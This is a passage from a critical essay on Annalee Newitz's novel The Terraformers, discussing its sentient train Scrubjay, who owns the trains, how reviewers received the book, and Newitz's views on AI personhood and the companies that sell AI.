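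Misha's worry is a good one, and the right to refuse the work only partly answers it. The engineers gave the trains seats and sleeping berths, so they clearly meant them to carry passengers. They could also have made the trains enjoy that work, much as Verdance designed the Archaeans to bond with the land. Nothing suggests that they did, but a train that loved its route would have trouble finding out whether it had been designed to. The strongest evidence against the worry is that a train can leave its passenger-carrying body and go into town in another one.

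### Scrubjay

Scrubjay, the train at the center of the third part, plans each run around the stops passengers request, and keeps recalculating to make the trip efficient while still including the views the route is famous for. Bay quotes the figures for one run, on which Scrubjay flies through four sunrises and carries 4,567 passengers with 210 seats and 40 berths, or about eighteen passengers for each seat or berth. Scrubjay's stops keep changing as people make new requests, unlike the fixed stops in the worms' puzzle.

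Scrubjay can also hear everything passengers say. In the early days, Scrubjay listened in to learn what customers wanted or to pick up news from other planets, but gradually began to feel guilty because the riders did not know the train could hear them. In recent decades, Scrubjay has avoided analyzing conversations unless there is a safety risk.

Bay thinks this restraint separates Scrubjay from typical AI and smart systems, which collect as much data as they can. It does show a conscience, and apparently nobody ordered the change. But the change took Scrubjay centuries, and it is an incomplete remedy, because a train that listens for danger has to analyze at least some of what it hears. Scrubjay also doesn't seem to have told the passengers. Misha, by contrast, can't stop his body from reporting on everyone around him without Sulfur's film or a nearby cow.

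The novel's trains have lives outside work. Newitz recalled on Science Friday asking Jeffrey Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transit agency, what a sentient train would do for fun, and he immediately said strategy games. Scrubjay plays one called *Sunbuilders* with two other trains, Peach and Contrail. The trains also sing together, using sounds from all the places they have visited.

Scrubjay uses a smaller body to go into a city. Newitz told Rheannon that trains move their consciousness into these bodies. Reboil calls Scrubjay's a remote, which would mean that Scrubjay's mind stays in the train. The rescue at Lefthand fits Reboil's description better, because Scrubjay needs a former lover's help to get both the remote and Moose back to the main train. If the body is a remote, Scrubjay visits friends with the same technology that the trespasser in the first chapter uses to eat wildlife.

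Scrubjay's romance with Moose begins when the cat admits to having nowhere to live and Scrubjay offers a temporary place on board, where Moose chats with the passengers. They go to a game arcade, where a bot called Cimell invites Scrubjay to play a painstaking simulation of the Farm Revolutions. The game has no dragons and takes a very long time to play, and people tell Cimell that it isn't fun. Moose and Scrubjay become lovers while Moose is living inside Scrubjay.

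Newitz told Literary Hub that they wanted to show love between very different creatures who share a cause, or who both like video games. When The Stranger asked how queer this future is, Newitz said that the cat and the train are both nonbinary, and that gender doesn't map very well onto sex between them. Newitz also sees the couple as a political alliance, in which Scrubjay gives people the freedom to move and Moose tells them the truth about the planet's history. This relationship needs more goodwill from the reader than any other in the book, and it works partly because Newitz gives the couple such ordinary things to do together.

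### Who owns a train?

Nobody owns Scrubjay, the flying train. Haines calls the trains commodities, along with the other beings that engineers decant from proprietary templates. He is right about Destry but wrong about the trains, which Spider City's engineers designed and grew under the self-rule that the treaty guaranteed. By Verdance's reasoning, Spider City would own the trains because it paid for them. The city doesn't claim to own them, because under its rule they are people from the start.

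The trains belong to the Flying Train Fleet, a self-governing workers' cooperative that provides public transit for the planet. Verdance might have tried to claim a share in the design, since Misha was company property when he helped plan the network. But Emerald had approved the trains' self-government along with the rest of the plan.

Nine centuries later, Scrubjay and Moose work out from the old records what that approval meant. Under League law, a planet with a self-governing community of this kind cannot count as private, so Emerald had disqualified Sask-E from private status.

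## Reception, and what Newitz says about real AI

Critics have been kinder to *The Terraformers* than ordinary readers have. Most professional reviewers praised its inventiveness and hopefulness, even when they found the characters thin. On Goodreads, the novel averages about 3.3 stars out of 5 from roughly 7,400 ratings, and nearly a quarter of those ratings are one or two stars.

### Invention, hope and new kinds of people

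Paul Di Filippo reviewed Newitz's book for the Washington Post a few days before publication. In the review, which The Day also ran as *'The Terraformers' is a dazzling look at the distant future*, he said the book had enough ideas for half a dozen lesser books and was never tedious. Publishers Weekly compared Newitz to Becky Chambers, who writes gentle stories about people looking after each other in space, and to the much wilder Samuel R. Delany. The Chambers comparison may have hurt the book, because several Goodreads reviewers expected another Chambers and were disappointed.

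In Scientific American's *If Future Humans Terraformed a New Earth, Could They Get It Right?*, the novelist Siobhan Adcock welcomed a climate novel that doesn't assume everyone is doomed. She also liked its broad definition of a person. Once humans are no longer the only people, she wrote, we have to reopen questions about natural resources and representative government. She concluded that people might be "a planet's best resource," an awkward phrase to use as praise because the company in the book counts its workers among its assets.

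Haines admired how each part brings in new kinds of people, until the humans give way to a train and a cat. He saw this as an alternative to the usual story of humanity ruining nature, because many species build a planet together. A profile in the Los Angeles Times (2023) called the redefinition of a person the most compelling thing in the novel.

Reading Reality, a review blog, picked out the ownership theme and compared the book to "The Measure of a Man," a *Star Trek* episode in which a court has to decide whether the android Data is Starfleet's property. The comparison is good, although Destry, unlike Data, has no court to go to.

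### Flat characters and familiar politics

Mark Athitakis, who reviewed the novel for the Los Angeles Times, called it ingenious and said it owed as much to E. P. Thompson, the historian of the English working class, as to Isaac Asimov. But he found Verdance's leaders increasingly one-note, and the battles passionless compared with Newitz's enthusiasm for cities. He struggled to care about the characters, even when their homes blew up, because each part has a new cast.

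Many readers criticized how the book handles its characters. Mogsy, a Goodreads reviewer, enjoyed the first part but felt cheated when the story skipped seven centuries and left most of its people behind. Tyler, another reviewer there, found nearly all the characters either objectively good, objectively bad, or nuanced but not the focus. Adcock excused the thin villains, arguing that such a big premise needs broad strokes.

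The novelist Amal El-Mohtar reviewed The Terraformers for the New York Times Book Review in March 2023. The review site Book Marks has an unsigned excerpt that is almost certainly hers. The reviewer loved the novel's "weird vulnerable intimacy" but thought it raised more questions than it could explore, and that the planet's development left too little room for the characters to develop. The reviewer wrote that reading it felt "as if there were a limiter on the book itself."

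Campbell, who edits *SFRA Review*, wrote a much harsher, largely satirical review in which he pretended to admire the novel as an experiment where the reader must terraform a blank text by inventing everything Newitz left out. He needed an index card to keep track of the characters. He contrasted them with those in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* and Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed*, whose upbringing explains their politics. He said that only Destry, out of a couple of dozen speaking characters in *The Terraformers*, gets any background. This is a little unfair to Misha, whose troubles plainly come from how Verdance built him. Campbell also wondered how a company whose investors want quick profits could wait millennia for a return.

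Others shared his complaint that all the characters think like today's young progressives. Eden, in *Book Review*, a blog post from March 2024, enjoyed the story but found its heroes tiresomely righteous and its politics typical of the 2020s. BJ Lillis, on Goodreads, wrote that living for thousands of years seems to have no effect on the characters. Lillis also thought Newitz treats sentient earthworms as one more accessibility issue, when they ought to be a terrifying ethical problem.

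These reviewers didn't all dislike the politics. The SFcrowsnest reviewer, who is vegan, compared the characters' constant horror at meat and milk to being screamed at by a street preacher. A Goodreads reader named John, who describes himself as vegan, anti-capitalist and progressive, gave the book one and a half stars. Di Filippo had anticipated the charge of "woke righteousness" and rejected it. He thinks Newitz cares more about the texture of life than about preaching, and sometimes seems ready to forget the theme, as when an innocent terraformer discovers a multispecies strip club.

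deathisbad, in *SF/F Review*, offered an ingenious defense. On this reading the whole novel is a deadpan satire of an environmentalist cult that has kept its twenty-first-century beliefs unchanged for fifty thousand years. That would turn Campbell's main complaint into a point in the book's favor. But Newitz writes in the acknowledgments that they wanted "to dream up a more hopeful world," which doesn't sound like someone mocking the rangers. The satire of Verdance's sales pitch is clearly deliberate, and the satire of the ERT probably isn't.

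### What these faults cost the argument

The novel's one-note villains do the most to weaken its case against ownership. A reader who watches Verdance murder its workers could conclude that they need a better owner. Slavery's defenders often pointed to kind masters, so an argument against owning people has to work against a kind master too. A considerate owner would have tested the novel's case harder, though Newitz partly addresses the problem. Ronnie sincerely believes in the Great Bargain, and Destry thinks the company is within its rights to isolate its workers. Lillis also found a late conversation between an executive and her enslaved cook "truly spine-tingling," so Newitz can evidently write well about ownership between individuals.

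The changing cast is a smaller problem than the hurried ending, and may even help. Destry is dead by the second part, and Misha, whom she trained, is still property. Readers lose someone they liked but see how long ownership can last. The ending matters more because the third part, which Di Filippo found compressed and less lived-in than the others, is where the stolen genes and League law determine who owns what.

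If every sympathetic character already thinks like a modern progressive, the novel also misses a chance to show how being owned affects people's beliefs. Workers who have known nothing but Verdance might well accept that it owns them, as some of Destry's colleagues do. More characters like these would have given readers a stronger defense of ownership to argue with. Still, thin characterization doesn't weaken the argument that paying to make somebody is not a good reason to own them.

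The Book Marks excerpt calls the setting "post-scarcity," meaning a society that can make plenty of everything, and an awkward place for an allegory about late capitalism. If people on Sask-E could have whatever they wanted, it would be hard to see why anyone needed to own workers, a problem close to Campbell's question about drones. But the label doesn't fit very well, because the setting does have scarcity, much of it caused by the companies. Moose has nowhere to live, Spider City nearly loses its water, and only the rich can buy the longest lives.

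Irene, a Goodreads reader who gave up at 40 percent, objected that the novel makes personhood depend on the ability to speak. Its heroine thinks it wrong to take milk from somebody who can't give permission. Irene replied that a cow weighs almost a ton and can refuse by kicking, and that requiring verbal consent would exclude people with aphasia, who have lost language through brain damage. This is a fair point against the Great Bargain, but it has less force against Spider City, whose rule for who counts as a person doesn't mention speech.

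### Prizes, and a train as a citizen

The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association lists *The Terraformers* among the nominees for the 2023 Nebula Award for best novel. The novel was also a finalist for the Locus Award for best science fiction novel, which went to Martha Wells's *System Collapse*, about a security android that used to be company equipment (Locus, 2024). Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 2024* ranks *The Terraformers* fourth out of ten, behind novels by Wells, John Scalzi and Ann Leckie. Wells had supplied an admiring quotation for the publicity of *The Terraformers*.

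In the main scholarly reading of the novel, Bay uses the word "posturbanism" for cities that many species and machines build together, in keeping with the landscape. She takes "cheap nature" from the historian Jason W. Moore, who argues that capitalism depends on getting nature, including human beings, to work for little or nothing. Verdance's workers fit this well. She contrasts cheap nature with Donna Haraway's "sympoiesis," or making-with, in which different kinds of beings produce a world together.

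Bay then turns to research on real cities by Federico Cugurullo and colleagues, who use the term "AI urbanism" for the growing role of self-driving vehicles, robots and city-wide software in running urban life. They suggest this could lead to an "autonomous city," where AIs do social and managerial work without supervision. For Bay, Scrubjay shows how an AI could become more than a tool and contribute as a member of society. She points to the train's independent judgment, sociability and growing conscience about passengers' privacy.

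Independent judgment alone wouldn't make Scrubjay a citizen, though. A company could own an AI that ran a whole city unsupervised and still served the company. Bay points to a related danger, citing Cugurullo's finding that in Masdar City, an experimental development in Abu Dhabi, companies' economic interests came before social and environmental ones. Scrubjay differs from a company-owned AI mainly because nobody owns the trains and they govern themselves.

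Bay also concludes that Newitz, "instead of denouncing capitalism," wants readers to understand how it works and find ways to change it. This is hard to reconcile with a plot in which companies fire on their own neighborhoods and then lose the planet. Haines more convincingly describes the democratic public planet as Newitz's alternative to interstellar capitalism.

None of these critics uses the novel to argue about the rights of real AI. Bay comes closest, but her subject is cities. Newitz has made the connection themself, mostly while talking about a later book.

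### *Automatic Noodle*

That book is *Automatic Noodle*, a novella published in August 2025. It takes place in San Francisco in the 2060s, after California has won a war of independence from the United States. Robots fought in the war, and the new nation has rewarded them with a few rights. They can move around and work, but they can't vote, join a union or open a bank account. Four of them quietly start a noodle restaurant, which the law doesn't allow them to own.

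Gizmodo lists it among the Nebula finalists for best novella, an award El-Mohtar's *The River Has Roots* won. *Here are the winners of the 2026 Hugo awards* (Liptak, 2026) lists both books in the Hugo novella category.

One of the four robots, Staybehind, was built as a soldier and has never considered what work he might enjoy. While helping to paint the restaurant, he discovers that he loves interior decorating. Newitz discussed him with Leah Worthington in a mid-2026 podcast interview, *Robot Futures with Annalee Newitz*, and said that work is not bad unless it is coercive. The Boring Fleet says much the same about the trains in *The Terraformers*.

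Newitz explained the thinking behind the novella in *Robots are obsessed with 1990s web aesthetics* (2025), published in their newsletter, The Hypothesis. People writing about AI usually ask whether it will take our jobs, whether it will destroy us, how to make it obey, and when it will do the work nobody wants. Newitz compares these to the questions white people asked about Black people during Jim Crow. Newitz would rather ask where robots will want to live, how they will cope with traumatic memories, and how they will choose to alter their bodies.

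The comparison is strong for the question about unwanted work, which only makes sense from an employer's point of view, but weaker for the question about destruction. Black Americans were people with ordinary human needs, and white fears of them were largely invented. Nobody yet knows what a new kind of mind would want or be able to do, so someone with no wish to own it could still reasonably worry.

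Newitz also predicts in the newsletter that AI people, if they appeared now, "would be oppressed." Newitz says that companies trying to build human-equivalent minds won't call them people or even creatures, and that the word "superintelligence" reduces them to an economically valuable function. Verdance does something similar when it calls its workers a biological labor force.

This was already too sweeping as a description of the whole industry. About six weeks earlier, in April 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had announced a research program on whether its models might have experiences that matter morally. That August it let some of them end persistently abusive conversations. But Anthropic also kept selling access to the models, so its program counters only Newitz's complaint about what companies are willing to consider, not the one about what they sell.

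### Building people to sell them

Newitz was skeptical of the industry's stories well before this. In a March 2023 episode of the podcast Our Opinions Are Correct about ChatGPT (*Episode 125 Transcript*), they called science fiction "basically part of the hype cycle." A year later, in *Episode 149*, they discussed the Voight-Kampff test, which the police in *Blade Runner* use to identify artificial humans. As one would expect from the inventor of the InAss ratings, they found all such tests in science fiction "extremely sus."

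In the interview with Worthington, Newitz defined artificial general intelligence as a human-equivalent consciousness and said it is very unlikely to emerge from large language models. But Newitz wanted to take the leaders of AI companies at their word. According to Newitz, these leaders describe the coming machine both as a god that will save everybody and as a product that they will own and sell. Newitz argued that the machine would be a slave if it had a mind like ours.

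The forecast is the weakest part, because language models have improved very quickly and the leaders of several AI companies expect human-level systems within a few years. But the moral argument doesn't depend on the forecast, since its premise is that the companies succeed.

Newitz returned to the subject in KQED's *Language, Landscapes and Robot Minds with Annalee Newitz*, which Sloan (2026) announced on August 14 in *Dream Machines revs up*. Newitz said they were "not convinced" that present language models are people, but that everyone should be thinking about what happens if they are. They added that the business model of most of the companies behind these models is "to build people and then buy and sell them."

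The companies would object to the word "people." They say they are building intelligence, and a system might do everything a human mind can do without feeling anything. Newitz rules this out by defining general intelligence as a kind of consciousness. The companies could also say that they rent out access to their models and seldom sell them outright. Slaveholders also rented people out, so this is a poor defense if a model is a person.

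Newitz wavers on how much attention AI rights deserve. They told Worthington that debating the rights of a future AI distracts from the rights of human workers, and that people will treat AI as badly as they treat each other until they learn to do better. They said regulation should start with workers, consumers and the human data that goes into the models. Yet in the same interview they said they would join the "robot resistance" if robots like theirs existed. Both concerns are reasonable, and lawmakers could protect workers from surveillance without first settling questions about machine minds.

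On KQED, Newitz said they were a "ruthless anthropomorphizer" who could feel compassion for the microphone they were speaking into, but not so much for ChatGPT. They objected to thinking of AI as disembodied, because its bodies are data centers, which companies tend to put in poorer places where users never see them. They also wondered whether language models write so easily because language was never very special, and whether something else makes humans interesting.

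This is awkward for Newitz, because in *The Terraformers* doubters usually learn from speech that somebody has a mind, as they do with the earthworms. Language models already speak fluently, and the doubt is about whether anyone is there, so removing a limiter would not resolve it.
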